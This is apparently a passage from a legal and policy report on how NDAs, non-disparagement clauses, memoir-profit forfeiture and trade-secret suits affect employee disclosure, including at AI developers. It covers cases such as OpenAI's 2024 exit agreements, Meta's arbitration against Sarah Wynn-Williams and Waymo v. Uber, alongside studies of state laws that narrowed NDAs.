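A British court reached a similar result in *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000). George Blake, an officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had spied for the Soviet Union. In 1961 a judge sentenced him to 42 years in prison, but he escaped in 1966 and settled in Moscow. His autobiography came out in London in 1990. By then the information in it was no longer secret and prosecutors could not reach him, but his publisher still owed him about £90,000.

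The House of Lords awarded that money to the Crown. English courts normally compensate the victim of a breach of contract but do not take the other party's profits. The judges made an exception because Blake had promised in 1944 never to publish official information, and because ordinary damages would not have protected the state's interest in keeping its officers to that promise. They said such awards should be exceptional, so a British company cannot count on one when a former employee writes a memoir.

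Governments have recovered or pursued much larger sums since.

| Author | Book | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Snepp, CIA | *Decent Interval* (1977) | Lost all profits and had to submit future writing |
| George Blake, MI6 | *No Other Choice* (1990) | Lost about £90,000 that his publisher still owed him |
| Matt Bissonnette, US Navy SEAL | *No Easy Day* (2012) | Agreed in 2016 to pay about $6.8 million |
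| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | *Permanent Record* (2019) | Judgment in 2020 for more than $5.2 million |
| John Bolton, national security adviser | *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) | Judge refused to stop the book; government dropped the suit in 2021 |

Bolton's case shows that an injunction can do little once copies of a book are in the shops. It also shows how politics can enter the review process. After the career official who reviewed his manuscript told him she had no further changes to request, the White House began a second review.

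A named author will almost certainly be noticed, whereas prosecutors have charged fewer than three leakers for every hundred referrals. Taking the profits mainly reduces B, the benefit of disclosing in the deterrence model, and only the monetary part of it. Snepp's book stayed on sale, so an author who wants the public to know what happened can still achieve that. Someone who leaks anonymously to a reporter has no royalties to lose. The remedy should therefore deter unauthorised memoirs far better than anonymous leaks.

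### How common company agreements are, and how broad

The economist Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate that about 57% of US employees have signed an NDA. In a large 2014 survey by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, only about 18% of workers were bound by a noncompete, which forbids people to work for a rival.

The legal scholars Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman examined confidentiality agreements from federal trade-secret lawsuits. While 77% of the agreements named trade secrets, 97% covered anything the company deemed confidential, whether or not it met the legal definition of a trade secret. Forty percent contained no exceptions, even for facts that were already public or that the employee knew before taking the job. The sample comes from companies willing to sue, so it may overstate how strict a typical agreement is, but it is a fair guide to what an employee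 of a litigious company has probably signed.

At an AI developer, a contract this broad covers even a failed safety test that trade-secret law might not protect. It also leaves employees unable to tell which disclosures carry a real risk, the same weakness the Franks committee found in Britain's old section 2.

### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at Brown & Williamson, then one of the largest American tobacco companies, until it fired him in March 1993. His severance package required confidentiality. Later that year the company accused him of breaking the agreement and suspended his benefits. His daughter had a serious illness and needed the health insurance, so he signed a stricter agreement to get it back.

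Wigand nevertheless began to advise the Food and Drug Administration in secret, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said the company knew nicotine was addictive and manipulated its effect. CBS had not signed any agreement itself, but its lawyers feared it could be sued for tortious interference, which means inducing someone to break a contract. In November the network broadcast the programme without the interview.

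Brown & Williamson sued Wigand that month and obtained a restraining order from a Kentucky court. A few days later he testified anyway in Mississippi, whose attorney general was suing the tobacco industry. *The Wall Street Journal* published his testimony on 26 January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February. The company dropped its suit in 1997 as part of a proposed settlement between the industry and the states.

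The agreement delayed the interview by about six months. It affected CBS, which had a great deal of money and no personal stake in the story, more than it affected Wigand, who had signed it. The delay would probably have been longer if he had not had a lawsuit to testify in. He also suffered for speaking. His former employer hired investigators to compile a dossier on him and gave it to journalists, and he ended up teaching high school for a fraction of his old salary.

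### Why unenforceable terms still silence people

Courts refuse to enforce some secrecy terms, such as those that would hide a crime from the police. These terms can still deter people from speaking if they don't know the terms are unenforceable or can't afford to find out.

The best evidence concerns noncompetes, which a few states, including California, have long refused to enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara compared workers across states and found that those with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not local courts would enforce the clause. Many workers in states that do not enforce noncompetes still gave the clause as a reason for turning down a rival's offer. The link between noncompetes and fewer moves is a correlation, and companies may mainly use noncompetes with people who would have stayed anyway. But that explanation fits less well with the reasons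 workers gave for refusing offers.

In later work, Prescott and Starr found that about 70% of employees with an unenforceable noncompete wrongly believed that a court would enforce it. The researchers then told some of these employees that the clause was unenforceable. This changed their beliefs and made them more willing to consider working for a competitor, but many still counted the clause as a reason to stay. Meirav Furth-Matzkin found something similar in experiments with tenants. People who read a lease containing an unenforceable term were much more likely to pay for repairs that were legally the landlord's responsibility.

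The employees who discounted the correction may have had good reason. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a winning defendant can lose a lot of money. In a hypothetical case, a former employee sees a 5% chance of a lawsuit, is certain to win it, and would spend $300,000 on the defence. The expected cost of speaking is $15,000, even though a court would not enforce the clause.

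People may react differently to an NDA than to a noncompete, because an NDA requires only silence while a noncompete keeps them from working in their field. Staying silent is usually easier than turning down a job, which suggests that an unenforceable NDA would silence people at least as easily as an unenforceable noncompete keeps them from taking jobs. Studies of states that narrowed NDAs test this more directly.

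### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the spring of 2024, people leaving OpenAI received a separation agreement that obliged them never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned by working for a set time. For long-serving staff, this equity was often worth millions of dollars and made up most of what they owned.

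Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. He left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He said the equity he stood to lose, about $1.7 million, was roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published the documents. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that allowed the company holding the staff's equity to cancel the equity of a former employee who did not sign a release. The papers also let it exclude people, even if they kept their shares, from tender offers, the organised sales that were the only practical way to turn the equity into cash. Altman may well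 have signed the long set of papers without reading the clause on cancellation, but somebody at the company had drafted it and others were using it. When staff asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company reminded them that not signing the release could affect their equity.

A court probably would not have allowed any of this. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was egregious and unusual, and a company that offers people only what they already own gives them nothing in return for their silence. But the threat worked. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote after his release that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Staff did not need to estimate how likely OpenAI was to find out and sue, because the penalty followed from not signing. As far as they could tell, it was nearly certain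 and very large.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, but they still had to protect confidential information. The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. They noted that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

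In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. By late 2025 the SEC had announced no action against the company.

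Several of those who left have since criticised OpenAI under their own names. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, asked a court to let them file a brief opposing the company's plan to restructure. Some might have spoken out anyway, but at least one has said that he had kept quiet only because of the equity.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company had begun removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

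### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clause within a week of the first report, but Meta has spent almost two years enforcing one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy when it was called Facebook. Meta fired her in August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement that barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its staff, according to Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026).

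Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. It describes sexual harassment by a senior executive, efforts to please the Chinese government, and the targeting of advertisements at unhappy teenage girls. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta says the book is full of inaccuracies. Meta took the dispute to arbitration, where someone other than a judge decides it in private, because the severance agreement required it. It has not sued for libel, in which the truth of the book would be central.

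The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, ruling that the company would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She was not at the hearing. Her lawyers say Meta had sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years, according to PPC Land. Gowen could not stop the book because the publishers had not signed the agreement. Macmillan said that the order had "no impact" on it and that it would keep promoting the book, Fortune (2025) reported. CBS had been in the same legal position with Wigand, as an outsider to the contract, but had backed down.

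#### The book sold anyway

If Meta wanted to keep the allegations in *Careless People* from the public, it failed. The book sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States and reached number one on the *New York Times* list, as the author's lawyers note in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026). Pan Macmillan's *Careless People* page calls it a number one global bestseller. The attempt to silence the author probably helped sales, since it was in the news for weeks and the publisher now uses it in the book's description.

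The order has been much more effective against the author, Wynn-Williams. The journalist Emily Maitlis interviewed her just before it took effect, and writes in *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) that this first broadcast interview was also the last. PPC Land reports that before Wynn-Williams appeared at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, Meta warned in writing that attending could be a breach. She sat on the stage and said nothing. The order did not stop her from testifying to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025.

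#### The price of each breach

In its arbitration claim, Meta seeks $50,000 for each violation of the severance agreement, plus other damages and any book proceeds from violations. In March 2026 it also asked the arbitrator now handling the case to fine her a further $1,500 for each violation of the emergency order. The $50,000 is a sum Meta is claiming, though politicians have described it as a fine she already faces whenever she mentions Facebook. According to Slashdot, Meta said in September 2025 that she had not yet had to pay anything.

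The claim is large enough to frighten almost anyone. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that, according to Meta, she accepted a $780,000 payout when she agreed to arbitrate disputes. Sixteen violations at $50,000 each would cost her $800,000, more than the entire payout.

#### Whether she had a choice

Meta's best argument is that Wynn-Williams agreed to the terms voluntarily and took the money. People may sell their right to criticise someone, and the courts held Snepp to a promise of silence although he was writing about a matter of great public interest. Wynn-Williams replies that she signed under duress. She says Meta required her signature before it would repay more than $300,000 in business expenses that she had put on her own cards, and let her keep her health cover while she recovered from dangerous complications of childbirth. If that is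 accurate, her position was a lot like Wigand's. She also argues that Meta gave up its right to enforce the clause when it later promised publicly not to force sexual harassment claims into arbitration.

Her other main argument is that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has decided that the speech is unlawful, and that it is far broader than the clause. She says Meta now treats almost any public appearance as promotion of the book, even a talk about AI or digital warfare in which she never mentions the company. This objection is stronger than duress in one respect, because even if she signed freely, a promise not to disparage Meta does not rule out public appearances.

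The arbitrator who took over the case declined to lift or clarify the order. Wynn-Williams then sued in federal court in California on 25 June 2026, and in August her lawyers asked the judge to throw the order out. The order was still in force at the beginning of December, about 21 months after it was issued through an emergency procedure. Neither the arbitrator nor the court has yet decided whether the book broke a valid contract.

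#### The effect on other people

Wynn-Williams delivered the annual Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026 without discussing what she had seen at Facebook. In an essay published around the same time, she describes rehearsing her sentences and worrying "which word will produce the next legal letter" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*). Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* argues that such threats frighten many people besides the target. This is plausible, and Wynn-Williams's complaint alleges that Meta intends it. Potential authors might take some comfort from her book's sales, and from Meta's statement six months after publication that she had not yet had to pay anything. But the claim against her is still open and could bankrupt her.

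Maitlis asks what an employee of Anthropic, Google or Meta could do if they saw something that looked like a danger to humanity. From January 2027, Britain will ban NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination. The ban would help with part of what Wynn-Williams describes, but not with an engineer's worries about a model.

### Dismissals for leaking

Employers do not need a court or an arbitrator to punish a suspected leaker who still works for them. Several AI companies have punished suspected leakers this way.

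In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, The Information reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Even by his own account he had sent an internal document outside the company, which a typical NDA forbids, but he seems to have regarded this as normal research practice.

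Meta dismissed about 20 people in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to dismiss more. A few weeks earlier, its head of information security had warned staff about leaks in a memo that itself soon leaked. Also in February, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, resigned. He said xAI had told him to either delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors or lose his job. Musk had already talked about the model in public.

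Dismissal does less harm to an employee whom a competitor wants to hire. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines Lab parted with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Wired reported an allegation, which it could not verify, that he had shared confidential information with competitors. OpenAI announced almost immediately that it had hired him, and one of its executives told staff that the company did not share the start-up's concerns. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund that manages billions of dollars. Both men were unusually sought after, and the 20 people at Meta, whose names the company did not publish, may have had a much harder time.

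## What employees disclosed when US states narrowed nondisclosure agreements

Between January 2019 and January 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stop employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. Because the rules changed in some states but not others, researchers could treat the laws as a natural experiment. If NDAs were silencing employees, people in these three states should have started to disclose more than people elsewhere. Researchers have looked for that difference in online reviews of employers, news articles, safety inspections and job advertisements.

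### What the laws changed

States passed the laws in response to the MeToo movement, which exposed sexual harassment and assault that NDAs had kept hidden. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, signed an NDA in 1998 after a colleague alleged that Weinstein had tried to rape her. The agreement barred Perkins from discussing the allegation with anyone, even the colleague.

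*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) and the working paper *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) describe how the three laws differ.

| State | In force from | Conduct employees may disclose | Agreements affected | Covers NDAs already signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Those an employer requires for a job, raise or bonus | Yes |
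| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation, harassment | Employment contracts and settlements | No |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Discrimination, retaliation, harassment | Employment terms that the employer imposes without negotiation | No |

None of the laws affects clauses that protect trade secrets. New Jersey's also expressly allows employers to keep business plans and customer information secret. Each law prohibits retaliation against people who speak out, and in New Jersey an employer who tries to enforce a forbidden clause has to pay the other side's legal fees.

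A separate California law, the STAND Act, bans settlements that hide sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination. Research reported by Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) found none of the dramatic harms critics had predicted. Survivors told the researchers that being forced to stay silent had left them isolated, afraid of enforcement and struggling to find work.

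### Comparing the change with the change elsewhere

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because employees everywhere may have become more outspoken in these years. The studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the law = change in states with the law − change in other states

In an invented example, the average rating that employees give their employers falls from 3.5 to 3.2 stars in California and from 3.5 to 3.4 in Texas. Researchers would attribute 0.2 stars of California's fall to its law, since ratings there would presumably have fallen by 0.1 anyway. This estimate is correct only if ratings in the two states would have changed equally without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether ratings in the two states changed by similar amounts before the law.

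Sockin and his co-authors also compared industries. NDAs covered about 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services, and a law against using NDAs to hide misconduct should have more effect where more people have signed them. This comparison helps separate the effect of the NDA laws from that of other laws the same states passed at about the same time, such as requirements for harassment training, which could have changed ratings in every industry.

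### More criticism on Glassdoor

The final version of this research, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It uses millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers anonymously. The main results appear in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). After the laws:

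- average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly because of companies that already had low ratings
- mentions of harassment rose by 24%
- the section of each review that lists drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section that lists good points stayed the same length
- reviewers offered 6% more advice to management and became less likely to hide details about themselves.

The list of good points did not change, which suggests that people had not simply become more talkative. If they had, both lists should have grown. The gap between good and bad employers also widened, whereas a general rise in discontent would probably have lowered everyone's ratings.

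The effects are noticeable but modest. Only about one in fifty reviews in the data for the 2022 draft mentioned harassment, so a 24% increase means roughly one more such review for every 200 reviews. The reviews are also unverified.

An NDA could influence even an anonymous review, because the employer may try to identify the reviewer. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote about them, although most of the suits failed. One article for human resources managers recommended that all new staff sign NDAs, so that the company could later send a stern letter to anyone who posted a bad review. Glassdoor's anonymity already gives reviewers some protection, so laws that narrow NDAs might have a larger effect on what people say under their own names.

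The estimated size of the effect depends partly on extrapolation. Sockin and colleagues explain in the draft that they estimated how much more ratings fell for each extra percentage point of NDA coverage, then multiplied by 60, the average coverage. This assumes the pattern would continue down to an industry with no NDAs, but the lowest coverage in their data was 41%.

### More news articles

Holstead and colleagues studied press coverage of 2,293 US public companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies based elsewhere, allowing for trends in each industry and for each company's size and finances.

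| Type of article | Change per company per quarter | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All press articles | +0.243 | Yes |
| Financial news | +0.004 | No |
| Non-financial news | +0.275 | Yes |
| Non-financial news, companies with more staff than the median | +0.558 | Yes |
| Non-financial news, companies with fewer staff than the median | +0.079 | No |
| Articles citing employees or anonymous sources | +0.015 | Yes |
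| The company's own press releases | +0.059 | No |

The average company had 3.9 articles a quarter, so the first figure is an increase of about 6%, or one extra article per company per year. The negative share of non-financial articles rose by one percentage point, while the positive share did not change. Share prices reacted about 30% more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that the articles contained information that was new to investors.

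Larger companies may account for the increase because more people there know any given fact, which makes the source harder to identify. This explanation fits the deterrence model. But newspapers also write more about large companies, and the increase came only from companies the press already covered heavily.

The evidence that the laws led employees to disclose more is weaker than the overall increase in articles suggests. The rise in articles citing employees or anonymous sources amounts to one extra article per company every 17 years, only about 6% of the total rise, though reporters may well use a tip without mentioning it. The researchers found these articles by searching for phrases such as "people familiar with the matter", which may refer to people who aren't employees.

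Legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime, the subjects to which Holstead and colleagues attribute the rise in non-financial news, account for only 0.024 of the 0.275 extra articles. They are the only subjects with significant increases. More than four-fifths of the rise is in a leftover category that includes product launches, partnerships and mergers, and the change in that category is not statistically significant. A separate search of the articles' text did find more coverage of alleged misconduct, but the increase was only 0.012 articles per company per quarter.

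### Safety complaints and working conditions

Complaints to a regulator involve more serious claims than most Glassdoor reviews. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. In states that restricted NDAs, whistleblowers prompted significantly more inspections, and reported violations rose. The effect was stronger in industries that use NDAs heavily. Injuries then fell at sites OSHA had inspected after a tip.

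Federal law already protected workers who complained to OSHA, even if they had signed an NDA. If the new laws caused the increase, NDAs had been deterring reports that they could not legally prevent. Prescott and Starr found something similar for unenforceable noncompetes.

deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft, looked at what happened to working conditions and hiring. They counted 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020, although many of those laws were much narrower than the three above and mainly concerned sexual harassment. Using about 50 million job advertisements, they compared locations of the same company in states with and without such laws.

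Vacancies filled 2.1% faster where the laws applied, a reduction of less than a day from an average of about 38 days. Injuries, safety violations and other breaches of employment law fell, and fewer people left their jobs. The proposed explanation is that NDAs make it hard for good employers to prove they are good, because job seekers cannot tell whether employees are content or just not allowed to complain. Once employees can complain freely, companies have more reason to improve.

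The fall in injuries is less convincing than the hiring result. The researchers did not adjust injury counts for hours worked, and total hours also fell, so people may have had fewer accidents simply because they worked less. Cheng and colleagues also found that when OSHA inspected a company's sites in affected states, injuries rose at its sites in other states. If a company merely shifts its safety efforts from one state to another, comparing its sites makes the shift look like an improvement. For example, if injuries fell by ten in Illinois and rose by ten in Indiana, the comparison would show a benefit of 20, even though the company's total number of injuries had not changed.

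The laws may also have harmed some of the people they were meant to help. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang examined more than 50,000 venture-backed start-ups and found that weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8%. The drop was mostly among junior women and at small or male-dominated companies. One explanation is that these employers expected the laws to lead to more public complaints, which would mean they thought NDAs had kept complaints from becoming public.

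### Whether the laws caused the changes

#### MeToo and news coverage

The most obvious alternative explanation is MeToo, which made people everywhere more willing to report harassment, perhaps especially in the states whose politicians responded with new laws. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges from women in these states were already rising the year before the laws took effect. They also found that the Weinstein scandal temporarily lowered Glassdoor ratings more than a year before any of the laws passed, so publicity alone can lower ratings.

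News coverage of NDAs peaked in the year before the laws. When the researchers accounted for this coverage, the estimated effects on ratings and on hidden identities shrank, but most of each remained. Publicity is also one way a law can work, because few employees read statutes and many probably learned of their new rights from the news.

Other checks make it less likely that the MeToo movement alone explains the results. Holstead and colleagues got similar results when they compared the three states only with others that voted Democratic in presidential elections. deHaan and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which probably had similar attitudes to harassment, and found that employers filled vacancies 3.3% faster on the side with the law.

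#### The pandemic

The Illinois law took effect about two months before Covid-19 began to close workplaces, so almost all the data from Illinois after the law come from the pandemic. Covid-19 gave employees new reasons to complain about safety, and it affected some states and industries more than others. In the 2022 draft, complaints to OSHA rose only about a year after the laws, which could easily be a pandemic effect. The hiring result hardly changed when deHaan and colleagues left out 2020, but that doesn't rule out a pandemic effect on injuries or OSHA inspections.

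#### Headquarters and workplaces

Holstead and colleagues sorted companies by headquarters, although state employment law usually depends on where people work. They use a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article about Amazon to illustrate how employees talk to reporters, but they count Amazon as unaffected because it is based in Washington state, even though it employs many people in California. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller. But the results could also reflect something else that happened to companies based in these states, such as growing press interest in Californian technology firms. The adjustment for industry trends only partly accounts for this.

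The studies of inspections and hiring mostly avoid this problem because they use each workplace's location. deHaan and colleagues also report that company profits rose, but for that result they again had to use the location of the company's headquarters.

#### The broadest law and the smallest effect

Holstead and colleagues estimate that non-financial coverage rose by 0.126 articles per company per quarter in California, compared with 0.448 in Illinois and 0.542 in New Jersey. If the laws caused these increases, California's should have had the largest effect, because it covers every kind of unlawful act at work and applies to NDAs that people had already signed. The Illinois and New Jersey laws apply only to new agreements, so most employees there were still under their old NDAs when the increase began.

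Employees may not have known about these limits, and employers may have stopped enforcing old clauses to avoid bad publicity. But something other than the laws could also have produced this pattern. With only three affected states, standard statistical tests can also overstate how certain the results are.

#### Protection from retaliation

Even if the laws did cause people to speak, it is hard to say which part of them mattered. They voided some NDA clauses and also strengthened protection from retaliation. In the deterrence model, voiding clauses reduces an employee's chance of losing a lawsuit, and protection from retaliation reduces the harm the employee expects at work. New Jersey's rule on legal fees also reduces the cost of winning a lawsuit. Any of these changes could explain why Glassdoor reviewers hid their identities less often, so a state that copied only the ban on NDA clauses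 might not get the same results.

The Glassdoor study is the strongest evidence that NDAs suppress reports of misconduct, because its comparison between industries rules out many other causes. The news study is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. All the studies measure what happened on average at ordinary employers, where a typical complaint concerns a manager's behaviour, and none examines AI developers separately.

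### Trade-secret clauses were never part of the experiment

The studies cannot show how well NDAs protect technology, because the new laws still let NDAs cover it. An engineer in California who published a secret design covered by an NDA would have breached a valid agreement in 2020, just as in 2018. Glassdoor also asks reviewers not to post trade secrets, so its reviews would be a poor place to look for leaked technology even if the laws had stopped NDAs from covering it.

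Financial news did not change, so the laws did not simply increase every kind of coverage. This is weak evidence that NDAs still protect business secrets, because financial news in this study means subjects such as earnings, revenues and dividends, which public companies have to report anyway. Measuring how far NDAs protect technology would require a state to stop enforcing trade-secret clauses while others continued, and none of the laws in these studies did that.

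A similar gap affects employees who worry about dangerous AI. In 2022 California extended its rule to severance agreements, which can no longer bar former staff from disclosing unlawful conduct at work. A former employee who signed one of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements could therefore still report illegal harassment there, but the rule would not have covered a warning about a risky model if the company had broken no law.

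## Civil trade-secret suits

The state laws that narrowed NDAs did not change trade-secret law, and companies use it far more often than governments use their secrecy statutes. The legal data company Lex Machina has counted more than 1,000 federal trade-secret cases a year since 2017, while prosecutors bring one or two media-leak cases a year under the Espionage Act. In a 2010 study of federal trade-secret cases, David Almeling and colleagues found that the owner had accused an employee or business partner in more than 85% of them.

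### What the owner has to prove

Before 2016, companies mostly had to sue under state law. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. The main exception is New York, which relies on judge-made law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal claim with very similar elements, and trade-secret owners often bring both claims together.

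The owner must define the secret specifically. "Our training know-how" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the defendant took it or it was already public. A particular recipe for mixing training data would be specific enough. California makes owners identify the secret with reasonable particularity before they can demand the other side's documents. Otherwise a company could search a rival's files and then define its secret to match whatever it found. In 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that the 2016 Act has no such rule at the start of a case, though the owner must still be specific to win.

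The secret must also have actual or potential economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out. Model weights pass this test easily. Knowledge of a failed experiment can pass too, since a rival who learns of the failure saves the cost of repeating the experiment.

The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, such as passwords, limits on access and NDAs. These measures need not be perfect, but a company that lets visitors browse its code freely may lose trade-secret protection for it.

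Finally, the owner must prove misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft, bribery or inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. A person also does so by disclosing or using the secret without consent, if they knew or had reason to know that it was obtained through such means. Independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) are lawful. Under the "reason to know" test, a new employer can be liable for secrets that a recruit brings, and the outcome of several of the AI disputes depends on this test.

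### What a court can order

In extraordinary circumstances, the 2016 Act lets a judge send US marshals to seize property before the defendant hears about the lawsuit. The trade secret's owner must show that the defendant would probably hide or destroy the evidence if warned. Judges have rarely granted these requests. In one early case, marshals seized a company's contact lists from a former employee who had ignored an earlier court order.

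Injunctions are much more common. A judge can order people to return files, stop using a secret or stay off a particular project, and can do so within weeks, long before a trial.

Damages cover the owner's loss and any further profit the defendant made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the judge can award up to twice that amount on top. A $10 million loss could therefore cost the defendant $30 million, plus the owner's legal fees. An owner who sues in bad faith can have to pay the defendant's fees.

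### What employees may take with them

General skill and experience belong to the employee, but they are hard to separate from trade secrets when a researcher has spent three years training language models and remembers which ideas failed. Many courts treat a memorised secret the same as a copied one, but lawsuits tend to concentrate on files because memorising a secret leaves no download log. A departing employee can legally join a direct competitor but cannot take proprietary information along. Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, calls this distinction easy to state and difficult to enforce.

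California, where most of the leading US AI developers are based, has refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872. Companies there cannot use them to stop employees from taking secrets to a competitor, which makes trade-secret law more important.

The law also stops protecting a secret once it is generally known. The owner can still sue whoever disclosed it, but strangers who read it in a newspaper can use it. Damages cannot restore the secret, and few employees could pay them. If an engineer with $2 million in savings publishes weights that cost $500 million to train, the company can win its case and recover only a small fraction of that cost.

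#### The inevitable disclosure doctrine

Some states let an employer block an employee's move to a new job without proof that the employee took or intends to take anything. The employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using its trade secrets.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks and bottled tea, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which owned the rival brands Gatorade and Snapple. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. The court compared PepsiCo to a team whose player leaves with the playbook to join its opponent before the big game.

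Illinois courts accept the doctrine, and courts in several other states have used some form of it, often cautiously. California rejected it in 2002 because it would work like a noncompete the employee never signed. The 2016 Act also limits it by requiring federal judges to base any employment conditions on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

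### Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, many of them about lidar, the laser sensors that measure a car's surroundings. He resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy that August for a reported $680 million.

Waymo grew more suspicious when, according to its complaint, a supplier accidentally copied it into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own design. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Judge William Alsup referred the matter to federal prosecutors, ordered Uber to return any files and told it to stop Levandowski from working on lidar. Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him for failing to cooperate.

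The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe that any trade secrets had reached Uber, and the jury never decided whether any had.

Levandowski fared much worse at first. Google had taken him to arbitration for breaking his employment agreements, partly by recruiting colleagues for a competing business, and by March 2020 he owed it $179 million. He filed for bankruptcy. He also pleaded guilty to one of 33 criminal counts of trade-secret theft, and in August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, to begin once the pandemic had eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence. Uber later agreed to pay a substantial part of his debt to Google.

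The case could either deter or embolden an engineer tempted to copy files. The penalty was nominally ruinous, and Levandowski lost his job and spent several years in litigation. But Waymo took more than a year to sue, and he avoided prison.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he sold about $7 million of xAI shares, copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own storage and accepted a job at OpenAI. A temporary order blocked him from taking the job and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. The judge could make that order even in California because xAI had evidence of copying and did not have to rely on what Li knew. Li denies wrongdoing in the suit, as The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk's xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)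 notes.

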